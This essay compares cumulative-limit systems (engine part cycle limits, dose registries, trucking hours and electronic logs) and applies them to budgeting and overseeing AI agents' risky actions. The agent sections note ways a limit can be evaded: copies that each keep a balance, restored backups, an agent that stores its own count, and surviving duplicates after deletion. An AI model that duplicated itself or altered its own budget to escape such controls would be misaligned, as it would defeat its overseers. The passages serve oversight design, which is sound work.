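US regulations require a limit on the number of flight cycles for each engine part whose failure is likely to endanger the aircraft. The FAA's *Engine life-limited parts* (2007) lists disks, hubs and shafts as typical examples. The FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009) describes an acceptable way to determine this limit for a rotating part.

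1. The manufacturer writes a flight profile, which gives the engine power needed at each stage of a flight, including taxi, take-off, climb, cruise and landing. The profile has to allow for the range of weather and airport altitudes the engine will meet.
2. Engineers use the profile to calculate the part's speed, temperature and stress throughout the flight. They look hardest at places where stress concentrates, such as holes and the slots that hold the blades, and they check the calculations against measurements from test engines.
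3. They then load samples of the metal, or whole parts, over and over to learn how many cycles it takes to start a crack. The crack that counts is about 0.030 inches long and 0.015 inches deep, or roughly 0.8 by 0.4 mm.
4. Even identical parts crack at different times, so the engineers choose a number of cycles at which only about 1 part in 1,000 would have such a crack. This is the safe life.
5. The FAA reviews the evidence and may set a lower number. The result is the approved life, at which the airline must retire the part.

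If 1,000 disks reach a limit set at the 1-in-1,000 level, about 999 should not have even this small crack. The airline scraps them all because it cannot be sure of finding the cracked one.

The reliability of the approved life depends on how well the assumed flight profile matches real flights. A manufacturer can assume the most damaging value for everything and do little checking, or it can assume more realistic flights, which may justify a longer life but require more work to confirm that airlines fly that way. In both cases the FAA expects it to keep reviewing its assumptions, for instance by studying flight records and inspecting retired parts. A new owner may use the engine differently, and a change to a neighbouring part, such as a heavier blade, can shorten the life of an unchanged disk.

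Cycle limits also assume that the part had no flaw when it was new. In 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 111 people, because of a defect that had formed in an engine disk's titanium during melting. The disk's cycle limit could not have accounted for this defect. FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* (2007) attributed about 40% of recent cracks and failures in rotating parts to manufacturing flaws. It kept the cycle limits but also required manufacturers to assess how flawed parts would behave. Where the data do not allow a full risk calculation, a rotating part must be able to survive a further 3,000 cycles, or half its certified life if that is shorter, with a surface crack of the size in step 3. This margin is for undetected cracks, and airlines must still remove a rotor from service if they find a crack in it.

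### The limit of validity

The fuselage and wings are a harder problem than a disk, because an airline cannot simply replace them. Regulators long relied mainly on inspections and on structures that could tolerate one broken piece. But in the early 1970s the British regulator set limits for some airliners, such as 60,000 flight hours for the Boeing 707, according to an FAA presentation (2011). A similar limit would have let Aloha's 737, a different aircraft, fly for another 24,500 hours.

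The Aloha accident showed that many small cracks, each hard to detect, can suddenly link up. Engineers call such cracking widespread fatigue damage once the structure can no longer carry the loads it must withstand. At first the FAA mostly dealt with cases as they appeared, and the Flight Safety Foundation counts about 100 FAA orders on the problem. But the FAA (1999) later asked its advisory committee for rules that would stop any large airliner from flying beyond a specified number of cycles.

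The final rule came more than a decade later. It gave manufacturers between 18 months and five years to develop inspection programmes, and airlines a further two and a half to six years to adopt them (Werfelman, 2011, *Crackdown on Fatigue*). Each airframe now has a limit of validity, a set number of flight cycles or hours (Tim, 2026, *89,680 Cycles*). Tests and analysis support the claim that the maintenance programme will prevent widespread fatigue damage up to that limit. An aircraft beyond the limit may still be sound, but nobody has shown that it is, so the airline must stop flying it unless someone produces evidence for a higher limit.

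### A disk used at two thrust ratings

Airlines can run some engines at different maximum levels of thrust, called thrust ratings. More thrust puts more stress on a disk, so the manufacturer may set a different cycle limit for each rating.

In an invented example, a disk has a limit of 20,000 cycles at the lower rating and 15,000 at the higher one. It has flown 8,000 cycles at the lower rating and 6,000 at the higher.

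1. At the lower rating it has used 8,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.4 of its life.
2. At the higher rating it has used 6,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.4.
3. Together that is 0.8, so 0.2 of its life remains.
4. The airline can fly it for another 0.2 × 15,000 = 3,000 cycles at the higher rating, or 0.2 × 20,000 = 4,000 at the lower.

This is the same sum of fractions as the daily noise dose. Engineers call it Miner's rule, and its record in tests is mixed.

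Now suppose the record shows 14,000 cycles but doesn't give the ratings. The airline would have to assume that all of them were at the higher rating, which leaves only 1,000. It loses 2,000 flights because the ratings are missing. Some parts lose this much even with perfect records. The FAA (2002) gives the example of a tail rotor blade that fits two models of helicopter. Once an operator has used the blade on the model with the lower limit, that limit applies to it permanently.

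A flight doesn't always count as exactly one cycle. Some manufacturers have formulas that count more or less than one cycle per landing, depending on how harsh the conditions were, according to *Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts (LLPs) Traceability* (2020) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Some engines also have special ratings for flying after another engine has failed. These involve higher speeds and temperatures, and the maintenance manual may require adding extra cycles to the total when pilots use them.

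### Back-to-birth records

A back-to-birth record is a part's complete history from the factory to the present. It starts with papers showing that the part was new and had zero cycles. Each operator then adds the engines and aircraft that carried the part, with the dates, cycles and thrust ratings, and workshops add their own papers. The record must include even a delivery flight between two storage sites.

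American law usually doesn't require records of a part's entire history. In 2009 a helicopter parts company, Phoenix Heliparts, complained that a local FAA office was demanding these back-to-birth records. The agency's lawyers agreed with the company on the law in FAA's *Determining Life Status of Life-Limited Parts* (2009). An operator has to show "with a sufficient degree of certainty" how much of a part's life has been used. It needs back-to-birth records only if its other records are too incomplete to establish that figure, which the FAA expected to be rare.

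Companies that lease out or buy aircraft commonly demand the full trail anyway. The price of a used disk depends on how many cycles it has left, and an owner who cannot document them may be unable to sell it. IATA traces the earliest demands to real calculation errors and parts of doubtful origin. It sees no obvious reason for many later ones, but says each quickly becomes standard because nobody wants a part that the next buyer might reject. Owners often cannot get the extra papers years afterwards, so a sound part can lose its value.

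IATA's members have an interest in simpler paperwork because they bear much of this cost, but the FAA's legal position supports them. An accurate total is enough to retire an ordinary part on time. The full history lets a buyer find an old mistake in the total, or recalculate the remaining life if the manufacturer changes a limit. For a disk with several thrust ratings, even calculating the current remaining life requires some history, and IATA's own standard record lists the cycles at each rating since new.

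Under the same guidance, if an airline goes out of business, the aircraft's owner can hire an engineering firm to certify the records, with a letter explaining why. If someone finds an error in an electronic record, the guidance has an authorised person add a signed and dated correction to the file. The practice is still developing. SAE International's *Component Traceability Requirements for Life-Limited Parts* (2024) defines back-to-birth records for landing gear. The Aviation Suppliers Association's *Committee Updates for Guidance Material and Best Practices for Life-Limited Parts* (2025) sets out a plan to send IATA proposed revisions that September.

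### Keeping expired parts off aircraft

Accident investigators and inspectors had found life-limited parts on aircraft after the parts had passed their limits. Congress responded by ordering a rule on what happens to these parts after removal, and the FAA issued it in 2002.

Most discarded parts have not quite reached their limits. They have a few cycles left, too few to justify installing them again, so mechanics used to put them in the scrap bin without updating their records. The FAA had seen scrapped parts return to service. The rule therefore applies every time someone removes a life-limited part, with an exception for parts that go straight back on the same aircraft or engine after maintenance. The person or company that removes the part must control it in one of several ways:

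- update its entry in a record-keeping system
- attach a tag or other record
- mark the part, either permanently or temporarily
- store it apart from usable parts, with a record of its status
- destroy it
- use another method the FAA has approved

The duty falls on whoever removes the part because they have both the part and its records at hand. If the tag is lost and nobody can establish how much life the part has used, it may not be reinstalled.

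The system is weakest after a part leaves the workshop. The FAA has no power to make people destroy their own property, and some owners keep expired parts in the hope that the manufacturer will later prove they can last longer. One commenter pointed out that a scrap dealer could take off a tag. The FAA agreed and recommended destroying or permanently marking parts before selling them for scrap, but did not require it. It also softened the proposed rule so that whoever removes a part only has to "deter" its use after it expires, rather than "prevent" it.

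### The AOG Technics fraud

These records help only if they are genuine. Between January 2019 and July 2023, the British company AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 aircraft engine parts with forged certificates of airworthiness. Its director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer and invented employees to sign them. Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.

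The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* reports that in 2023 an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether one of the parts was authentic, and Safran recognised that the certificate was fake. Regulators in Britain, the EU and the United States issued alerts, and airlines grounded aircraft around the world. The Serious Fraud Office estimates that airlines and manufacturers lost more than £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty in December 2025, and a London court sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison on 23 February 2026.

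Dubois adds in *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case* that thousands of the parts were second-hand and had papers that gave a false origin and status. It is unclear from either account whether any were life-limited. The 60,000 parts were worth £6.9 million, or about £115 each, which suggests that few were, since life-limited parts are expensive. But a forger who can alter a certificate of airworthiness could also alter a cycle count. Customers accepted the papers that came with the parts for over four years, and the fraud ended when one customer checked with the supposed source.

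### When an agent is copied, updated or moved

Software doesn't crack with use, so an AI agent's thousandth action need not be more dangerous than its first. There are two other reasons to retire an agent after a fixed number of actions. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, may have accepted only a certain total risk. Or the evidence of safety may cover only that many actions, which is also the reason for an airframe's limit of validity and Osogami's cap on sequences of actions.

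If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 risk of serious harm per action and its principal will accept a total risk of 1%, the union bound gives it a budget of 1,000 actions. After 400 actions, it has used 0.4 percentage points of the accepted risk and has 600 actions left.

Aviation has no rule for copying because nobody can copy a disk. If the operator makes four copies of the agent and each of the five keeps the balance of 600, together they can take 3,000 more actions, for a total risk of up to 3.4%. The five agents have to share the 600 or divide it among themselves.

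Suppose the operator installs a new version of the agent, and tests show only that its risk is at most 1 in 50,000 per action. The remaining 0.6 percentage points then allow 300 actions instead of 600. The calculation is the same as for the disk, with two versions in place of two thrust ratings. The operator should also recalculate when the agent's surroundings change, such as when it gets a new tool, just as an engine maker has to when it fits a heavier blade. An update does not justify resetting the count to zero, because the principal has already borne the risk of the first 400 actions.

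Aloha's inspection interval was reasonable for the flights Boeing had in mind but too long for the flights Aloha flew. An agent's action limit can fail in the same way. If the limit was set on the assumption that one action in 100 is irreversible, and the agent moves to a department where one in ten is, it will take ten times as many irreversible actions before reaching the limit. The operator would notice this only by comparing what the agent does with the assumption used to set the limit.

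Retiring an agent also takes more than deleting it, since there may be another copy or a backup. Canceling the passwords and permissions that let it act is more reliable. If the agent stores its own balance, restoring last week's backup also restores last week's balance. The operator should therefore keep the balance somewhere the agent cannot change it, and anyone who takes over the agent should get it from there rather than trust a file that comes with the agent.

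If the record is missing altogether, an agent with a lifetime budget should be treated as having none left, as the FAA does with parts. Resetting the count to zero would make losing the record the easiest way to get a new budget. If the operator knows the number of actions but not which version of the agent took them, it can count them all at the riskiest version's rate, as an airline would with the disk whose thrust ratings were missing.

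## One record across many employers: dose registries

A nuclear plant that hires a contract worker may have no record of the doses she received elsewhere, whereas an airline that buys a used engine disk normally gets the disk's cycle history with it. Suppose a pipe fitter helps refuel three American plants in one year and receives 20 mSv at each. Each plant's record shows 40% of the annual limit of 50 mSv, but her total of 60 mSv exceeds it.

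According to training slides from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, countries mostly handle this problem with a national dose registry, a central database of individual workers' doses. Contractors' staff need such a record most, because they move around and often do the dirtiest work. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant wrecked by the 2011 tsunami, 83 monthly external doses exceeded 5 mSv between April and June 2026. All of them went to contractors' workers, according to a July 2026 dose report from TEPCO, the plant's operator, although TEPCO's own staff made up about an eighth of the workforce.

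### From the badge to the next employer

Canada has one of the oldest registries, in operation since 1951. A pipe fitter's dose reaches her next employer there in four steps.

1. She wears a badge at work, and a licensed laboratory then reads it. As the Government of Canada's *The Journey of a Dosimeter* explains, technologists work out how much of the reading came from natural radiation and report only the rest.
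2. The laboratory files the dose with the National Dose Registry. Justice Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2021) require it to include her name and any earlier surname, her date and place of birth, her job category and her Social Insurance Number, which identifies her to the government for tax and benefits.
3. The registry adds the dose to her lifetime record.
4. Before she starts her next job, she downloads a summary from the registry's website and gives it to the new employer, who can subtract the total from her limit.

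The record is only as accurate as the badge readings. CNSC's *REGDOC-2.7.2, Dosimetry, Volume II*, the Canadian nuclear regulator's standard for laboratories, allows a reading of 4 mSv or more to be up to 33% below the true dose or 50% above it. A true dose of 12 mSv could therefore be recorded as anything from 8 to 18 mSv. At least once a year, an outside centre checks whether a laboratory reads consistently high or low by exposing at least 50 of the laboratory's badges to undisclosed doses. The laboratory's average result has to be within 10% of the true value.

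The total also depends on how the registry groups the years. Health Canada's *National Dose Registry* offers employers one summary that adds up the previous five calendar years and another that uses the regulator's fixed five-year blocks, which began in 2001. Canada's limits for nuclear workers are 50 mSv in one year and 100 mSv in five. A worker who receives 45 mSv a year from 2024 to 2027 has 90 mSv in the block that ends in 2025 and 90 mSv in the next, so she stays under the five-year limit in both. Her total over the previous five years would be 180 mSv.

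### How the American system differs

US employers must find out for themselves the current year's dose of anyone they are required to monitor. Under eCFR's *Determination of prior occupational dose*, they may accept a signed statement from the worker or her last employer. They must look further back only if they want to assign her to a planned special exposure, a rare kind of job for which the rules allow extra dose.

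If part of the record is missing, the employer must cut the worker's allowance by 12.5 mSv for each missing quarter in which she may have been exposed. In the NRC's example in the Federal Register (1991), someone who joins a company on 1 July without records may receive only 25 mSv for the rest of the year. The employer notes the gap but doesn't enter the assumed dose in her permanent record. Commenters had warned that assumed doses would mislead researchers. If a study overstates workers' doses, each unit of radiation looks less dangerous than it is.

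This is more lenient than the rule for engine parts, under which a part with a lost history may not fly again. It is also not fully cautious, because if the worker had received 45 mSv before July, the extra 25 mSv would take her to 70 mSv. The deduction applies only to gaps the employer knows about, and a worker can conceal one by leaving a job off her statement.

Some commenters asked for a "traveling dose history" that would move with the worker. The NRC declined because it has authority over licensed companies, not individual workers, though it noted that Japan had used a dose passport successfully.

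The NRC keeps a central database, the Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS). Companies in certain categories report to it once a year, and NRC figures for 2023 cover 169 of them. The database supports oversight and research, and workers can request their own histories from it. But if it conflicts with an employer's files, the employer's version takes precedence, according to the NRC's *Disclaimer and Limitations of REIRS Database*.

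Japan's registry dates from 1977. *Experience and Perspective on Radiation Dose Registry in Japan* (Asano and Ito, 2019) reports that nuclear operators and construction companies fund the registry. Each nuclear worker gets a central registration number and a passbook that records their doses, according to ATOMICA, a Japanese encyclopaedia of nuclear energy.

| | Canada | United States (REIRS) | Japan |
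|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Social Insurance Number | Usually Social Security number | Registry's own number |
| Who reports | Licensed laboratories | Certain categories of employer | Plant operators |
| How often | As each laboratory's licence specifies | Once a year | Once a year, and when a worker leaves radiation work |
| Who can see a record | The worker online; employers mainly through the worker | Authorised staff; the worker, or others with her signed consent | The worker through the passbook; operators and main contractors by query |
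| People on record | About 1 million, over 170,000 of them working now | Over 1 million in 2020 | About 450,000 in March 2011 |

The American figure comes from a 2020 copy of *Worker Health Data Registries*, an overview of US databases. In all three countries, employers must keep workers who have reached the limit away from radiation. The Canadian and Japanese records can help them do so before work starts, but REIRS data usually arrive too late. If a worker receives 45 mSv by May and changes jobs in June, REIRS may not show that dose until the following year.

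Another advantage of having laboratories report doses, as Canada does, is that they lose nothing when a pipe fitter reaches her limit, so they don't share her employer's incentive to underreport her dose and keep her working. This advantage disappears where a plant runs its own laboratory.

### Doses that never reach the record

The United States requires individual monitoring only for workers expected to receive more than 5 mSv a year (10% of the limit in older NRC guidance), so some doses go unrecorded. If five employers each expect to give a worker 4 mSv and consider only their own site, she could receive 20 mSv that nobody had to measure. The threshold saves a lot of paperwork on trivial doses, but it is suitable only if few workers receive many of them.

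Dose registries do not cover every job. ATOMICA reported in 2012 that Japan's registry left out workers at university research reactors, and that an estimated half of all radiation workers had employers not covered by the laws the registry serves. After the Fukushima accident, labourers who removed contaminated soil moved among many building contractors, so their records risked being scattered. Ito (2019), then head of the registry centre, describes how ten companies met to design a voluntary scheme, which started in November 2013. It uses the same worker number and passbook as the nuclear registry, and each system can query the other, according to slides published by the NRA, Japan's nuclear regulator.

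A national registry can also miss doses received abroad, because it has no automatic right to a foreign laboratory's results. When a worker moves to Canada, her earlier records have no Social Insurance Number on them. The two countries may also use different weights to calculate doses in sieverts, so adding their figures can give a wrong total. An American employer that cannot get the foreign records would have to make the usual deduction for each missing quarter.

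Even within one country, a worker can become separated from her dose record. According to *Privacy Impact Assessment Radiation Exposure Information and Reporting System (REIRS)* (Brock, 2023), when an employer submits no usable identification number, REIRS staff create a new one, which cuts the link between the worker and her past and future records. Participants in a Japanese discussion reported by the NRA wanted to replace the registry's own number with the national identity number because people lose track of the registry number. They also pointed out that whoever keeps a lifetime record has to last at least 50 years.

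### The lead covers at Fukushima

Combining dose records in a registry cannot show whether the readings are accurate. On 1 December 2011, a supervisor at a subcontractor called Build-Up told workers at Fukushima Daiichi to put lead covers he had made over their dosimeters. TEPCO's *Results of investigation on inappropriate APD usage during restoration work* (2012) found that five of the nine men working that day used the covers and threw them away the next day.

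He wanted to keep the workers' recorded exposure below the limit. The workers had recorded a meeting with him, and BBC's *Japan to probe Tepco radiation cover-up claim* (2012) quotes from the recording: "Unless we hide it with lead, exposure will max out and we cannot work."

The lead cut the readings by about 30%, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*, though the supervisor denied that it had any noticeable effect. A worker who used the cover all year and had a recorded dose of 50 mSv would have actually received about 71 mSv (50 ÷ 0.7). The companies corrected the five men's records in 2012, after the newspaper exposed the practice. Eight of the 12 workers on the job came from firms with no licence to supply temporary staff, which made it harder to say who was responsible for their doses.

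TEPCO surveyed its staff and contractors' team leaders and found no other case of lead covers on dosimeters. This is weak evidence, because reporting a case would have meant some of them admitting to an offence. The Japanese labour ministry's *Survey on actual practices of radiation dose control* (2012) also found no other lead covers, but it found incorrect dose data, groups sharing dosimeters and alarms set too high.

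The remedies addressed both the measurement of doses and workers' motive for hiding them, which is much weaker when they expect to keep earning. TEPCO began comparing the alarm dosimeters with a second badge and introduced protective suits with a transparent chest so colleagues could see the dosimeter. The ministry told employers to give workers their doses in writing and to rotate them between high-dose and low-dose work. It also noted that workers who reached the limit were moving to ordinary construction jobs.

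### One balance for many agents

A pipe fitter's dose record follows her from one employer to the next because she is the person at risk. With AI agents, the person at risk is usually an outsider, such as a customer, while the principal decides how many agents to run. An action budget could follow either the person at risk or the principal.

If ten companies each let their agents send a debtor up to three messages a week, he may receive 30 while every company's record shows that it complied. Only a record kept for the debtor would reveal the problem, but it would also list everyone he owes money to. That loss of privacy is probably justified only where the harm comes from many sources reaching the same person. For most harms, the budget should apply to the principal, which is already legally answerable and can be told to stop.

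The ledger then needs an identifier that the principal cannot easily replace. An agent's name is a bad choice because anyone can copy the agent and rename it. An account with an AI provider is little better if opening a second one takes five minutes. Chen's proposal to combine all accounts under common control works only if someone can tell which accounts those are. A company registration number or a verified personal identity would be harder to replace, although a determined principal could still set up another company. When REIRS cannot identify a worker, it creates a new number, which only loses information. If an AI registry did the same, the principal would get a new budget, so an unidentified account should start with no allowance, like an agent whose record is missing.

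Suppose a company is allowed to take 1,000 risky actions a month and uses three AI providers. If each provider enforces the limit separately, the company can take 3,000. There are at least three ways to prevent this.

- **The company keeps the balance.** This is cheap and private, but like the American worker's signed statement, it relies on someone who gains from a low figure.
- **The providers split the limit.** The NRC suggests this for a worker with two employers at once, who can each agree to stay below half of her limit. The company might get 400 actions on one platform and 300 on each of the others. No provider has to see another's records, but the company may run out on one platform while it has plenty left on the next.
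- **An independent registry keeps the balance.** This wastes less of the allowance, but every provider has to consult the registry and trust it.

A shared registry for agents would have to update much faster than one for workers. An agent can use a month's allowance in minutes, so a provider would need to reserve the amount before the agent acts. Otherwise, two agents could both see a balance of 600 and use 500 each. Software that divides and reserves budgets this way depends on correct identification of the principal.

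Speed also conflicts with privacy. NRC records in REIRS include a worker's name, birth date, Social Security number, employer, and the place and period of each exposure, which together form a partial work history. The NRC's contractor protects these records by keeping them on a server with no connection to the internet, but no employer could query such a server at the plant gate. An agent registry would have to be online all the time, so it could not be protected this way.

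The registry could instead record only the principal's identifier, the charge, the time and the edition of the table of charges for each action. The provider could keep the details for an auditor. When a provider checks a proposed action, the registry could report only whether the balance covers it, so that one provider doesn't learn how much business the company does with another. Even a record of charges and times would show a competitor when a company was busy, so the registry would need to restrict and log access.

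A second source of data, like the second badge at Fukushima, would make false entries easier to catch. The operator could compare the agent's log of payments with the bank's, and its log of emails with the mail server's. A team whose agent has used up its budget also needs another way to get its work done, such as people who can take over, because some teams will open a new account if the only alternative is to miss a deadline.

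## Limits that refill: driving hours and electronic logs

US rules restore a truck driver's whole allowance of working hours after a long enough rest, whereas a pipe fitter who has used up her radiation allowance in May cannot restore it by resting in June.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that regulates American trucking, sets these limits. For drivers who carry goods, FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives the main ones:

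- A driver may drive for 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.
- He must fit that driving into the 14 hours after he comes on duty. A long lunch does not extend the 14 hours.
- After 8 hours of driving, he must stop driving for at least 30 minutes.
- He may not drive once he has been on duty for 60 hours in 7 days or 70 hours in 8 days. Time on duty includes work such as loading.
- If he takes at least 34 consecutive hours off duty, the 60- or 70-hour count goes back to zero. This is the 34-hour restart, and it is optional.

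Under the FMCSA (2021) regulations, the 70-hour limit applies to drivers for companies that run trucks every day of the week, and the 60-hour limit applies to drivers for all other companies. Both limits count a driver's hours across all companies, so working for a second employer does not give the driver extra hours.

### A driver's week with and without the restart

Suppose a driver with a 70-hour limit starts on Monday and works from 6:00 to 20:00 every day, driving for 11 hours and loading for three. By Friday evening he has been on duty for 5 × 14 = 70 hours and has to stop driving.

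Without a restart, the driver must wait until Tuesday of the following week, when Monday's 14 hours drop out of the eight-day count. With a restart, his 34 hours off end at 6:00 on Sunday, and he can begin another 70 hours at once.

| | Days worked in the first two weeks | Hours on duty in those two weeks | Long-run average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restart | Monday to Friday, then Tuesday to Saturday | 140 | 61 |
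| Restart each time he reaches 70 hours | Monday to Friday, Sunday to Thursday, then Saturday and Sunday | 168 | 82 |

The driver who restarts is on duty for 98 hours in the first eight days, despite the 70-hour limit, because a restart restores all the used hours at once. Under a rolling count, hours return one day at a time as old days drop out.

### What rest is supposed to restore

Driving-hour limits refill on the assumption that rest removes tiredness. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) cites laboratory studies that found tired drivers react more slowly, miss things and make worse decisions. Sleep reverses much of this. The hours a driver worked months ago therefore have little bearing on how alert he is today, unlike a past radiation dose, which still adds to a worker's risk of cancer.

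It is less clear that 34 hours is the right length. The U.S. Department of Transportation described the restart as time to "recuperate from cumulative fatigue", but *TechBrief Investigation into motor carrier practices* calls the scientific evidence for it limited. The rule also counts hours off duty rather than hours asleep, so a driver who sleeps little during the 34 hours still gets a fresh 70 hours. A driver who returns after 33 hours does not, however well he slept.

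Limits on driving hours address only the extra risk from tiredness. Even a fully alert driver has some chance of a crash in every hour of driving. Rest does not reduce that risk, and it adds up over a career.

### The 2013 restart rule

In July 2013 FMCSA made the restart harder to use. Its *Hours of Service of Drivers* required the 34 hours to include two periods from 1:00 to 5:00 a.m. and allowed a driver only one restart every 168 hours (one week).

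The once-a-week limit would have held the driver in the table to an average of 70 hours a week instead of 82. The two-night requirement affected night drivers most. A driver who finished at 6:00 on Saturday morning could previously return at 16:00 on Sunday. Under the new rule he had to stay off until 5:00 on Monday, a break of 47 hours.

FMCSA defended the change with a field study of 106 drivers, which it said showed the value of a second night's rest. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade body, objected that the study had not tested the once-a-week limit. School Transportation News' *Hours of service rule remains controversial despite latest report on effectiveness* also reports the trade body's concern that the rule would put more trucks on the road during the day, when there are more cars. Congress suspended both restrictions in December 2014 and ordered a larger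 study. The following July, GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2015), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the first study had followed most accepted research standards but may have overstated how much the rule reduced crash risk.

FMCSA's *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Restart Study* (2017) reports the results of the larger study, which followed 235 drivers from 95 companies for up to five months each in 2015. The drivers kept their normal schedules. Cameras in the cab recorded crashes, near-crashes and other dangerous moments, wristbands tracked sleep, and the drivers took a three-minute reaction test on a phone several times a day. The researchers compared 3,287 restarts by the number of nights they included and by whether a full week separated them.

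| | 1 night | 2 nights | More than 2 nights | Under 168 hours between restarts | 168 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety events per 100 hours of driving | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Lapses per reaction test, working periods | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.08 | 2.94 | 3.09 |
| Hours of sleep per day, working periods | 6.48 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.55 | 6.58 |
| Hours of sleep per day, restarts | 8.86 | 8.83 | 8.32 | 8.57 | 8.71 |

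Drivers had no fewer safety events under the stricter conditions. They rated their sleep slightly better during two-night restarts, but this made no difference to their alertness back at work.

FMCSA concluded that the study had not met Congress's test of conclusively showing a greater net benefit from the 2013 rule, so the older, looser restart stayed. CCJ's *FMCSA says restart rollback based on study results* reported that the restrictions "did not enhance safety", which goes further than the evidence. The drivers were not randomly assigned to different restarts, and most were probably well below the limit. FMCSA's totals imply that they worked about 10 hours a day on 65% of days, or roughly 46 hours a week. A benefit for the few who worked 70 or 80 hours could easily be too small to see in an average across all the drivers.

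The study also compared different kinds of restart, so it doesn't show how well any restart works. Drivers slept about two hours more per day once off duty, which suggests that they had something to recover from. But they did no better on reaction tests during restarts than during working periods.

### From paper logs to electronic ones

All these limits depend on an honest record of hours. Federal rules have restricted truckers' hours since 1937, and Levinson writes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that drivers, employers and customers have evaded them ever since. With a paper log, a driver could write down fewer hours than he had driven.

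In 2012 Congress required most long-distance truckers to use an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the engine and records when the truck is being driven. The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began in April 2018. Trucks from before model year 2000 are exempt. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the requirement would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

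Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the electronic log mandate using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They used eight of the largest companies as a comparison group because these companies had installed electronic logs years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. Bad weather or a busy season should affect both large and small companies, so if small companies changed more than large ones when the mandate arrived, the mandate is a likely cause.

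Compliance improved. MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' account of an earlier version of the study, reports that inspectors found intentional hours violations, such as false logs, in 10.6% of inspections of drivers who ran a single truck of their own before the mandate, 8.0% when it began, and 6.0% under strict enforcement. University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that the published study found a 43% fall in hours violations for single-truck companies.

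Crashes did not fall with them. Between similar periods of 2017 and 2018, weekly crashes rose by 11.6% for the single-truck operators and fell slightly for the large companies. Part of the rise could reflect more freight or more small companies, so the researchers allowed for both. They still found that small companies' crash records did not improve relative to those of large companies, and may have worsened.

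Unsafe driving may be the reason. Inspectors recorded single-truck companies for speeding, following too closely and similar violations 248 times a week in 2017 and 356 times a week in 2018. Violations at large companies rose only 6.5%. The published estimate of the increase for single-truck companies was 26%.

Most of these drivers earn more by delivering more. A driver who used to cover 750 miles by driving at 60 miles per hour for 12.5 hours and hiding the last hour and a half would have to average 68 miles per hour to cover the same distance in 11 hours. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, in which people who can no longer break a monitored rule break another one instead.

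### Replies and later evidence

Steve Bryan, head of the trucking data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the one on crashes. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he reported that speeding violations fell sharply across the industry in the eight months after strict enforcement began, compared with the eight months before. He suggested that companies often install speed monitoring along with the logging devices, and that drivers slow down when the office can see their speed.

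Both accounts could be true. Bryan counted the whole industry, where a fall at larger companies could outweigh a rise among drivers who own their truck and have no company monitoring them. He also compared autumn and winter with spring and summer, while the three researchers compared the same months in two different years.

*Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022), a separate before-and-after comparison, found that the mandate had failed to reduce road deaths and may have increased them. Older data from medium and large companies had instead shown about 12% fewer crashes among trucks with the devices. But those companies had chosen to install them and may have used them to manage drivers better, which a company forced to buy them might not do.

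The evidence that the mandate caused more crashes is weak, and Scott and colleagues' data end only nine months after it began. The case that it did not achieve its goal is much stronger, because hours violations fell sharply but the predicted drop in crashes did not appear among the companies it affected most.

### Tampering and self-certified devices

Electronic logs are harder to falsify than paper ones, but some suppliers have made it easy. Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown* describes an official video in which a driver makes a phone call and, within seconds, has a new 14-hour shift on his device. Investigators also found companies that uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection, and records of trucks travelling at 130 miles per hour. At that speed, a 650-mile trip is recorded as five hours of driving, instead of the ten it would take at 65 miles per hour.

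Manufacturers certify their own devices, and no independent laboratory has to test them before they go on sale. Trucking companies buy the devices and may want ones that let drivers exceed the hours limit, so an honest manufacturer can lose business to a dishonest one. FMCSA has acknowledged that self-certification also let manufacturers re-register devices the agency had already revoked.

The agency revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than the year before, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026). In December 2025 it announced stricter vetting, in which staff would check each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and device photographs, and compare the application with the list of revoked devices (CDLLife, 2025). Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*, notes that this still falls short of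 the outside certification Canada uses.

On 12 November 2026 FMCSA removed another 121 devices from its list, about an eighth of the number registered in February. Companies had until 12 January 2027 to replace them, and their drivers were to go back to paper logs or logging software in the meantime. Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026) reports that one device was back on the list within a week, and that the overhaul of vetting announced in December 2025 could end self-certification. Mondaq's *FMCSA Makes Rule Changes Regarding Electronic Logging Devices In Commercial Vehicles* (2026) points out that many brands run the same underlying software, so removing them one at a time may not be enough.

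The fraud also makes the compliance figures less reliable. An inspector who sees a convincing false log records no violation, so some of the apparent improvement since 2017 may be due to more convincing falsification. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

### When an agent's budget should refill

Since software does not tire, a reset is justified only if something around the agent recovers.

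A reviewer's attention runs out and recovers. Suppose an employee can carefully check 80 of an agent's decisions a day, and the agent must stop when 80 are waiting. Each decision she checks can make room for another. If the budget instead refilled every midnight, she could return from a five-day holiday to 400 unchecked decisions. The operator should therefore refill the budget only as she checks decisions.

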